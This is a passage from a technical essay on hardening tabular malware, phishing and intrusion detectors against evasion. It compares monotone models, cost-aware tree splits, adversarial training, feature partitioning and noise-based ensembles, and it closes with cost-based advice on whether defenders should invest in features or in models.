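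Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust if the attacker can only raise the features and the model is monotone. Every feature of the altered file is then at least as high as before, so the score cannot fall. This holds however much material the attacker adds, because the proof doesn't limit the size of the change.

Both conditions are necessary. If an attacker can lower even one feature that the model uses, the guarantee fails. On EMBER, which contains many such features, the monotone neural network was less robust than the unconstrained one. A monotone model would be safe from the hidden pages that defeated phishing detectors if its features only counted things on the page, but a phisher can lower a feature that is a ratio by adding to its denominator.

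On the EMBER features that no known attack had lowered, Gimenez and colleagues found ordinary gradient boosting as robust as the monotone kind. The monotone constraint reduced the AUC from 93.8% to 86.7% with no measured gain in robustness. Its benefit is a proof of robustness that also covers untested attacks, as long as they can only raise the features. On the 40 features chosen by hand, the constraint lowered boosting's performance by 16 points, a loss few defenders would accept.

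ERDALT is a neural network designed to use more of EMBER's features. It feeds weighted sums of the features into monotone layers, and it is trained so that known attacks don't lower those sums. If each type of change always has the same effect on the features, a series of known changes can't lower the sums, so it can't lower the score either.

| Neural network on EMBER | AUC | Attacked files still detected |
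|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone layers only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Weighted sums only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT, also trained on attacked files | 85.5% | 100% |

The monotone constraint lowered robustness on the original features but raised it from 91% to 96% on the learned sums, a gain of only ten files in a test of 200. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the same change often affects files differently. For example, adding 1,000 bytes of text changes the share of each byte much more in a small file than in a large one.

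For an ordinary monotone model, someone must decide which way attackers can move each feature. ERDALT instead learns this from attacked files (1,033 in these tests), so it can miss changes that none of them contains.

### Tree splits that allow for the attacker

Monotone constraints ignore how hard a change is for an attacker. Robust tree splitting can account for this as it builds the tree. An ordinary algorithm tries many splits and keeps the one that best separates the training rows as they are. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Chen and others with the first algorithm that accounts for the attacker when choosing splits. In essence, if an attacker could push a row across a threshold, the algorithm scores the split as if the row were on the worse side.

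Suppose we train an ordinary decision tree on ten phishing sites and ten legitimate ones. All the phishing sites and one legitimate site have a bad certificate. Eight of the phishing sites and one legitimate site have a new domain. Splitting on the certificate makes one error and splitting on domain age makes three, so the tree splits on the certificate.

Now suppose the attacker has a budget of 2, repairing a certificate costs 2, and making a domain look old costs 8. All ten phishing sites can cross the certificate split, which raises its errors to 11, while the domain-age split still makes three. A robust tree therefore splits on domain age. It makes two more errors than the ordinary tree when no phishing site attacks, but eight fewer when all of them do.

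The choice of split depends on accounting separately for how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. If a single limit for all features were large enough to let an attacker turn a bad certificate into a good one, it would also let them turn a new domain into an old one, and neither split would look useful. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* accounts for these differences when training random forests and boosted trees.

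Judging splits one at a time can also be too pessimistic. Suppose every phishing site has two warning signs, no legitimate site has either, and each sign costs 2 to remove. With a budget of 2, an attacker can remove one sign but not both, so a tree that flags a site with either sign still catches every phishing site. But an algorithm that evaluates each split separately would reject both, because every phishing site can cross either one. To find the safe tree, the algorithm would have to track how much of the budget the attacker has already spent at earlier splits.

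### Training on the worst affordable change

Adversarial training avoids this problem because it attacks the whole model. The training algorithm looks for the most damaging change to each malicious row that the attacker can afford, then trains the model to classify the altered row correctly. With a budget of $B$, the aim is

$$\min_f \sum_{\text{malicious } x} \; \max_{c(x,x') \le B} \ell\big(f(x'), \text{malicious}\big) + \sum_{\text{benign } x} \ell\big(f(x), \text{benign}\big).$$

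This version leaves benign rows unchanged, because attackers alter only malicious ones. The two steps repeat, because each new version of the model has its own weak points.

The cost function encodes what the defender knows about the features. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the cost of each change, not the exact cost, because a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. But setting the bounds too low makes the features less useful to the model. If the defender assumes that every change is free, the assumed attacker can imitate any benign row, so no feature helps the model.

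A fixed budget also ignores what the attacker stands to gain. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the budget vary with the value of the attack:

$$B(x) = g(x) - \tau,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gain from a successful attack and $\tau$ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. Suppose a fraudster wants at least \$50 profit per payment. They would then spend up to \$150 to disguise a payment of \$200, and up to \$1,950 to disguise one of \$2,000. Training with a budget of \$150 for every payment would leave the large ones exposed. This formula assumes that the disguise doesn't reduce the gain. A fraudster who evades detection by cutting the payment from \$2,000 to \$200 has given up most of the money.

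On three datasets, Kireev and colleagues found that training with the same budget for every row could make a model less robust against profit-seeking attackers. Training with budgets based on the attacker's gain worked well against both these attackers and attackers with the same budget for every row.

Tree ensembles have to be trained differently because their scores have no useful gradient. The usual approach is to generate altered rows that evade the current ensemble, add them to the training data and fit more trees. This doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered data, and on EMBER it raised the AUC of a random forest trained by Gimenez and colleagues by 1.4 points. But it protects only against changes similar to those in training, as Kantchelian and colleagues showed with boosted trees.

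### Separate features for each tree

Feature partitioning assumes only that the attacker can change at most $b$ features, by any amount, so it needs no list of costs or examples of attacks. Calzavara and colleagues randomly divide the features into $2b+1$ groups of about equal size and train one tree on each. Changing $b$ features can affect at most $b$ trees, which leaves at least $b+1$ trees, a majority, unaffected.

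A single set of trees is not very accurate, because each tree uses only a fraction of the features. The algorithm therefore repeats the random division $r$ times and combines all the trees. It discards any set that is no more accurate than always predicting the larger class. The finished forest has $T = r(2b+1)$ trees, and each feature appears in at most $r$ of them.

An unaffected majority doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because some of those trees may have been wrong from the start. Suppose $w$ trees misclassify a row before the attack, and the attacker changes $k$ features. At most $kr$ more trees can become wrong, so the verdict is certain to survive if

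$$w + kr < \frac{T}{2}.$$

With $b = 1$ and 33 divisions, the forest has 99 trees. One changed feature can affect 33 of them, so the prediction stays correct if no more than 16 trees were already wrong. Two changed features can affect 66 trees, which is too many to guarantee a correct prediction. With $b = 5$ and 9 divisions, the forest still has 99 trees, but two changed features can affect only 18, so the prediction stays correct with up to 31 trees already wrong. Setting $b$ higher than the number of features the attacker can change lets the forest tolerate more wrong trees, but gives each tree fewer features to learn from.

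The paper tightens this count by ignoring trees that never test a changed feature on the row's path. On a breast cancer dataset with $b = 5$ and two changed features, the fastest version of this check guaranteed 89.2% accuracy, close to the true figure of 90.0% found by exhaustive search. With $b = 1$, it guaranteed nothing, although the true figure was 67.0%.

Calzavara and colleagues compared their partitioned forest, with $b = 5$, to an ordinary random forest and a "random subspace" forest, in which each tree uses a random fifth of the features. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can change zero, one or two features.

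| Data | Model | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (57 features) | Random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Spam | Random subspace | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Spam | Partitioned | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Wine (13 features) | Random forest | 98% | 87% | 15% |
| Wine | Random subspace | 97% | 92% | 71% |
| Wine | Partitioned | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | Random forest | 96% | 91% | 80% |
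| Breast cancer | Random subspace | 96% | 92% | 87% |
| Breast cancer | Partitioned | 95% | 93% | 90% |

On spam, partitioning lowered accuracy by 10 points without an attack and raised it by 59 points when the attacker could change two features. Much of that gain may come from tree size, because trees in the ordinary forest could grow without limit while those in the partitioned forest had at most eight leaves. The random subspace forest had the same limit and came within 7 points of the partitioned one. On wine, always predicting the larger class would be right about 73% of the time under any attack, so 79% is only a small improvement.

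For network flows, counting changed columns is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, because slowing down a connection changes its duration, rate and the gaps between packets at once. If random division puts these columns in different groups, one action can affect several trees in each set. Keeping linked columns in the same group would avoid this.

Knowing which features are cheap to change would help further. Suppose a defender splits the features into five groups, one per tree, and puts all the cheap ones in two of them. An attacker who changes every cheap feature then controls only two of the five votes, and the site is still caught if the other three trees are right. Against less careful attackers, the two trees with cheap features remain useful because they can tip the vote when two of the other three miss a site. Deleting the cheap features would remove that help.

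### Noise and random choice

Another way to reduce a model's reliance on a few features is to add noise to them during training. Lee and colleagues tried this with random forests on 51 features of web addresses and HTML, using about 142,000 pages. Their attacker replaced the values of a model's 20 most important features in a phishing page with those of a random benign page. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most phishing pages with few false alarms. Attacking half of the phishing pages lowered the area from 0.991 to about 0.89, and attacking all of them lowered it to 0.694.

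They then added noise to the ten most important features and trained a new forest, but this only shifted the weakness to other features. The new forest hardly used the feature that had previously mattered most and relied most on the share of internal links, which had ranked fourteenth. Phishers can change this share with a few lines of code. When the attacker copied benign values into the new forest's top 20 features in half the phishing pages, the forest's score fell from 0.987 to 0.791, lower than the original forest's score under the same kind of attack.

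A vote among 11 forests, each trained with noise on a different set of features, did much better. It scored 0.987 without an attack and 0.947 when the attacker built one such forest and targeted its top 20 features. Picking one of the 11 forests at random for each page gave only 0.900. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts pages to the output of the whole system, and they acknowledge that such an attacker could be more dangerous.

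Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) present a method called RESSAP in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. RESSAP uses a trained model to score each feature's importance and robustness. Importance is the loss of accuracy when the feature's values are shuffled, and robustness is high if adding small random noise to the feature hardly affects accuracy. The sum of the two scores is called "resilience". RESSAP then trains classifiers on subsets of top-ranked features, which vary in size. Half of the subsets are ranked by resilience, a quarter by importance and a quarter by robustness. RESSAP also adds noise to the training data and uses a random selection of the classifiers for each prediction.

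| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |

Feature selection made the largest difference, and random choice added only 3 points. These results are weak evidence about detectors in use, because the data consisted of 600 artificial rows with ten features. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge this and that they didn't compare RESSAP with other robust models. They also didn't test tree ensembles.

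The attack may also have been too weak. It looks for the nearest boundary by querying the model along chosen directions, which was designed for classifiers where one class occupies a convex region. An ensemble's boundary can be more irregular. The paper describes no limit on the size of the changes, and without one an attacker could copy a benign row. Two thirds of the attacks therefore probably failed more because the search was weak than because the model was robust.

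A more basic problem is that the resilience score measures how a model responds to random noise, which is unrelated to what an attacker can change. The length of a web address might score well even if an attacker can easily shorten it. If each feature matters equally in both tests, the two parts of the score cancel out and every feature gets the same resilience.

### A third factor or feature knowledge in another form

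Training is a third factor in the sense that it can change robustness while the features and the model family stay the same, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier with unsuitable weights.

But most methods that make a model more robust need information that ordinary training data don't contain. A table of unaltered websites cannot show that repairing a certificate takes a day and ageing a domain takes weeks. Someone has to supply this information, and mistakes in it reduce the gain in robustness.

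| Method | What the defender has to supply | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping substitutes | Which features can replace each other | A missing substitute gets through |
| Monotone constraints | Which way attackers can move each feature | Attackers lower the score by moving a feature the other way |
| Cost-aware splits or training | A lower bound on the cost of each change | Too high: evasion is cheaper than expected. Too low: the model gives up useful features |
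| Feature partitioning | The largest number of features an attacker can change | The guarantee fails if attackers change more |
| Noise or random choice | Nothing about the attacker | The model may come to rely on other cheap features |

Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a transformation of the features followed by a monotone model. But the transformation can be the whole detector by itself. If it outputs only the detector's verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, a model that returns this number unchanged is monotone. The theorem therefore holds even when the robustness came entirely from training, so it doesn't show that the features are responsible. It does show that the distinction between features and model depends partly on how we describe the detector.

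Feature partitioning is the strongest evidence that training can do more than encode what a defender knows about particular features. It limits how many votes an attacker can change, even though it treats all columns alike. Its guarantee still depends on an assumed limit on how many features an attacker can change, and a defender who knows which columns are linked or easy to change could choose better groups.

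An experiment could measure how much feature knowledge contributes to the robustness of cost-aware trees. A researcher would train the same ensemble on the same table three times, using the real attack costs, equal costs, and the real costs shuffled among the features, then attack all three models under the real costs. If the shuffled costs helped as much as the real ones, the gain would come from training against attacks in general. If only the real costs helped, the gain would come mainly from the information they give about what attackers can change.

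## Where defenders should spend their effort

According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), a security measure aims to increase the resources an attacker needs as much as possible while using as few of the defender's as possible. For a team that runs a tabular detector, this usually means working on the features before the model. A measure's value also depends on what attackers actually do, since protection against an attack that nobody tries is wasted.

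### How attackers evade deployed detectors

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients. They also examined phishing pages that a security company's image-based detector had been unsure about. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that 100 of 4,600 uncertain pages were deliberate evasions, though the slides of Apruzzese and colleagues give about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022. In the deliberate evasions, the phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, tricks that have worked for decades.

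This sample excludes pages that the detector confidently passed as legitimate, because they never reached the analysts, and a successful gradient attack could produce such a page. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove that no attacker uses gradients. For intrusion detection, elShehaby and Matrawy also consider gradient attacks less practical than blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

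*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker without gradients can still search by trying random changes and keeping the best. This works only if the attacker gets some feedback, and Facebook's spam detector gives little. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the first layers of this four-layer system block high-volume attacks, such as repeated queries, and that its verdict is not immediate. Defenders can therefore limit feedback without changing the features or the model.

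The same researchers studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The time people spend is therefore a better measure of an attacker's effort than the number of queries.

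### How long attackers can prepare

Allagan and colleagues based their prices on a 21-hour campaign length taken from *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They call it a median, but *DarkDNS* (2024) gives it as an average, measured from the start of a campaign to its last victim.

Other measurements of how long scam domains last vary widely. In *INFERMAL* (2025), phishing domains that the researchers reported to registrars stayed up for 70 minutes on average, and unreported ones for 61 minutes. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found a median lifetime of 118 days for domains in scam text messages, partly because scammers register the same names again. These studies cover different scams and define the end of a domain's life differently, so no single figure can establish how hard a feature is for an attacker to change.

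A campaign's length also limits only what a phisher can change after launch. A phisher can register a domain three months early for a small fee and wait. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between registration and detection for domains that phishers registered themselves, and 86 days for domains they compromised. A phisher who breaks into an established site gets its age without paying or waiting. Four units for domain age may therefore be too high for a patient phisher. Patient phishers may matter most, since Oest and colleagues attribute 89% of victims to a small number of highly successful campaigns.

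### An order of work

Defense starts with a list of every feature, who sets its value, and the easiest way to change it. The entries below are illustrative.

| Feature | Who sets its value | Cheapest ways to change it | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The phisher, through an issuer | Request a free one | Less than a day |
| Share of internal links | The phisher | Add hidden links | Minutes |
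| Domain age | The domain registry | Use a short link, break into an old site, or register early | Seconds to months |
| Flow duration | Mostly the intruder | Wait between packets | Minutes to set up, but a slower attack |
| Size of server replies | The victim's server | Send requests that draw different replies | Depends on the server |

The list should record the easiest way to fake each feature, which may not be the obvious one. For example, an attacker can fake domain age in seconds with a shortened link if the extractor checks the shortener's domain instead of following the link. The team should look for such shortcuts in real pages or traffic, because column names don't reveal them.

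Next, the team attacks the deployed model by altering only the features an attacker can easily change, using the margin calculation for a linear model or an exact search for a tree ensemble. It should also try a few changes chosen without knowledge of the model, which is closer to what most attackers do. If few malicious inputs get through, the features are not the problem and the money is better spent elsewhere.

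If many attacks succeed, the team needs to know which features attackers change to evade detection. In the eight-feature phishing table of Allagan and colleagues, the certificate was the first feature changed in 97% to 99% of evasions at base costs. With all 30 features, the most common first change accounted for only 37% of evasions of standard gradient boosting. These counts show which features the attack changed first, but not whether it could have succeeded by changing others, so the team should hold a feature's value constant, repeat the attack and count the remaining evasions. Suppose 80 of 100 detected sites can easily evade detection. Holding the certificate constant might leave 70 evasions and holding the links constant might leave 74, so neither feature would seem worth securing if tested alone, even though holding both constant might leave only 15.

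The team can then harden, supplement or remove those features. Hardening is usually the best option where a trustworthy source exists. Otherwise, the team can add a signal that is hard to fake. Removal is quick, but the team should check how much it lowers the detection rate at the same false-alarm rate.

Defenders can also use supplements that aren't columns in the table. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) suggest hand-written rules and entry barriers such as a credit card check, provided that getting past them takes more effort than fooling the model.

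The team should compare model families and training procedures in detail only after settling the feature set, because the ranking of models has changed from one feature set to another and an earlier comparison would need repeating. The comparison should use a fixed false-alarm rate and include attack families missing from the training data, since models that are equally robust to the attacks they were trained on can differ widely on others.

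### A worked example

Suppose a company's filter checks 1,000,000 legitimate pages and 1,000 phishing pages a month. It uses gradient boosting, with a threshold that produces 1,000 false alarms a month, or 0.1% of legitimate pages. Attackers have altered features that are easy to change on 40% of the phishing pages. The filter detects 95% of the unaltered phishing pages and 30% of the altered ones, so it misses 30 unaltered pages and 280 altered ones.

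The team can afford one of three options: a different model family, a feed of domain registration histories, or robust training on the current features. All the numbers are invented, and every option in the table produces 1,000 false alarms a month.

| Option | First-year cost | Unaltered pages detected | Altered pages detected | Pages missed per month | Typical cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
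| No change | $0 | 95% | 30% | 310 | 1 hour |
| New model family | $30,000 | 96% | 35% | 284 | 1 hour |
| Registration feed | $80,000 | 96% | 75% | 124 | 3 weeks, or $200 for an old domain |
| Robust training | $50,000 | 90% | 60% | 220 | 1 day |

Over a year, each extra phishing page caught costs about $96 with the new model, $46 with robust training and $36 with the feed. The feed costs the most overall but is the best value, and it also raises the attacker's costs the most.

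Fixing the false-alarm rate matters because, at its default threshold, the robustly trained model might detect 94% of unaltered pages and 70% of altered ones but raise 4,000 false alarms a month. If each takes five minutes to check, the extra 3,000 would take 250 hours. Yuan and colleagues warn that even a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate is harmful in practice. For this company, it would mean 10,000 more a month.

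The result also depends on how many phishers alter their pages. Robust training raises detection of altered pages by 30 points and lowers detection of unaltered ones by 5, so it catches fewer pages overall if less than one phisher in seven alters them. If fewer than 5% do, the new model costs less per extra page caught than the feed. The feed's advantage depends on phishers not learning to fake registration histories. If the feed's detection of altered pages fell from 75% to below 64.5%, robust training would be the better value.

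Raff and colleagues give a more general break-even calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A - z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are adversarial attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If an error on an attack costs $c_a$ and any other error costs $c_n$, their cost equation implies that robustness pays, before training costs, when

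$$p\,c_a (A - z) > (1-p)\,c_n z.$$

With equal costs, this reduces to $pA > z$. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Attacks are much rarer in the phishing example, at 400 in about a million pages. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model could lose no more than 0.04 points of accuracy and still be the better choice. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful as any other error, the limit rises to 3.8 points. But nearly all the pages are legitimate, so losing 3.8 points could mean about 38,000 extra false alarms a month, far more than the team could check. A detector therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms, in addition to a measure of the total harm from errors.

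Raff and colleagues recommend estimating how common attacks are by checking a random sample of predictions by hand. Here, a sample of 3,000 pages would contain only about three phishing pages, too few to show how many phishers adapt. The team could add phishing pages that users report, although user reports would miss any page that fooled everyone.

### When changing the model is the better purchase

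Suppose a second company with the same traffic already has the registration feed but uses logistic regression. A new domain adds 2 points to a page's score. Each of three easy-to-change features adds 1 point if it looks suspicious and subtracts 1 if it looks legitimate, and the filter flags any score above zero. A page with every warning sign scores 5, but a phisher can lower that to −1 by making the three features look legitimate while keeping the same domain. A tree can instead flag new domains that ask for a password, regardless of their certificates.

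Suppose the logistic regression detects 93% of unaltered phishing pages and 25% of altered ones, while a random forest on the same features detects 95% and 70% with no more false alarms. If switching to the forest costs $20,000, each extra page caught in the first year costs about $9. Another $80,000 signal that raised the linear model's detection of altered pages from 25% to 40% would cost about $111 per extra page. In the phishing experiment of Allagan and colleagues, protecting infrastructure features similarly helped the tree ensembles but hardly helped logistic regression.

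A team can spot this case early by also attacking a second model family during the first measurement. If most evasions disappear with the second family, the team should change the model before paying for new data.

Robust training is also easier to justify when attackers can get hold of the model. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found strings that it associated with trusted files and inserted them into malware, which the product then classified as benign. Anyone could buy the product and test files on it, so the vendor could not hide its verdicts from attackers. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in this case, but argue that in many others its costs outweigh the risk. They estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training,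 though for small tabular models the engineers' time may be the larger expense.

### What NIST's guidance covers

Vassilev and colleagues list three main kinds of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, formal verification, and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the most common prediction. All three apply to the model, and they reduce accuracy or require extra computation. Vassilev and colleagues don't list hardening or replacing features, although they recognize that attacks on network traffic and program files must respect constraints on the features.

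This omission is weak evidence against working on features. The taxonomy covers images, speech and text as well as security data, and a defender usually can't replace the pixels of a photograph with something harder to fake. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organization should decide what to deploy.

Their advice on evaluation is more directly useful. They recommend that researchers try to break their own defences, and measure accuracy and robustness together. A defence is a poor choice if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other. The registration feed in the worked example beats every alternative by that test, so the team only has to decide whether it is worth the price.

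### The case against relying on features

A feature that is hard to fake today may become easy to fake. Website certificates used to cost money, but services such as Let's Encrypt now issue them free. Attackers also have more incentive to get around a signal when it is successful. If many detectors used registration history, sellers of old domains would have more customers and a reason to offer more domains.

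Adding new signals also creates work that replacing the model does not. The team needs past values to train on, but many old phishing sites no longer exist, so they can't be measured. It must decide what the filter does when the feed fails, because treating a missing value as harmless gives phishers a reason to cause failures. Suppliers may change how they calculate a value, and new businesses will look suspicious until they have a history. In the worked example, the feed would lose its advantage over robust training if upkeep raised its first-year cost above about $103,000.

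Defenders who retrain a model still need to recheck its features. Raff and colleagues suggest regular retraining because an attack designed for the old model may fail on the new one. Retraining works best against attacks that exploit the details of one model. If every new version of a phishing detector relies on the site's certificate, getting a free certificate will keep working. An upgrade can also leave an old weakness in place. Miao (2023) found that a published technique for evading Google's earlier phishing detector still worked against the logistic regression classifier in its successor, although a page also had to get past a second classifier.

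The team should repeat the attack after every change to the extractor, the features or the model, and update its list of how hard each feature is to fake whenever a new service makes faking one easier. Confirmed attacks that the detector missed are the best guide to what to add.
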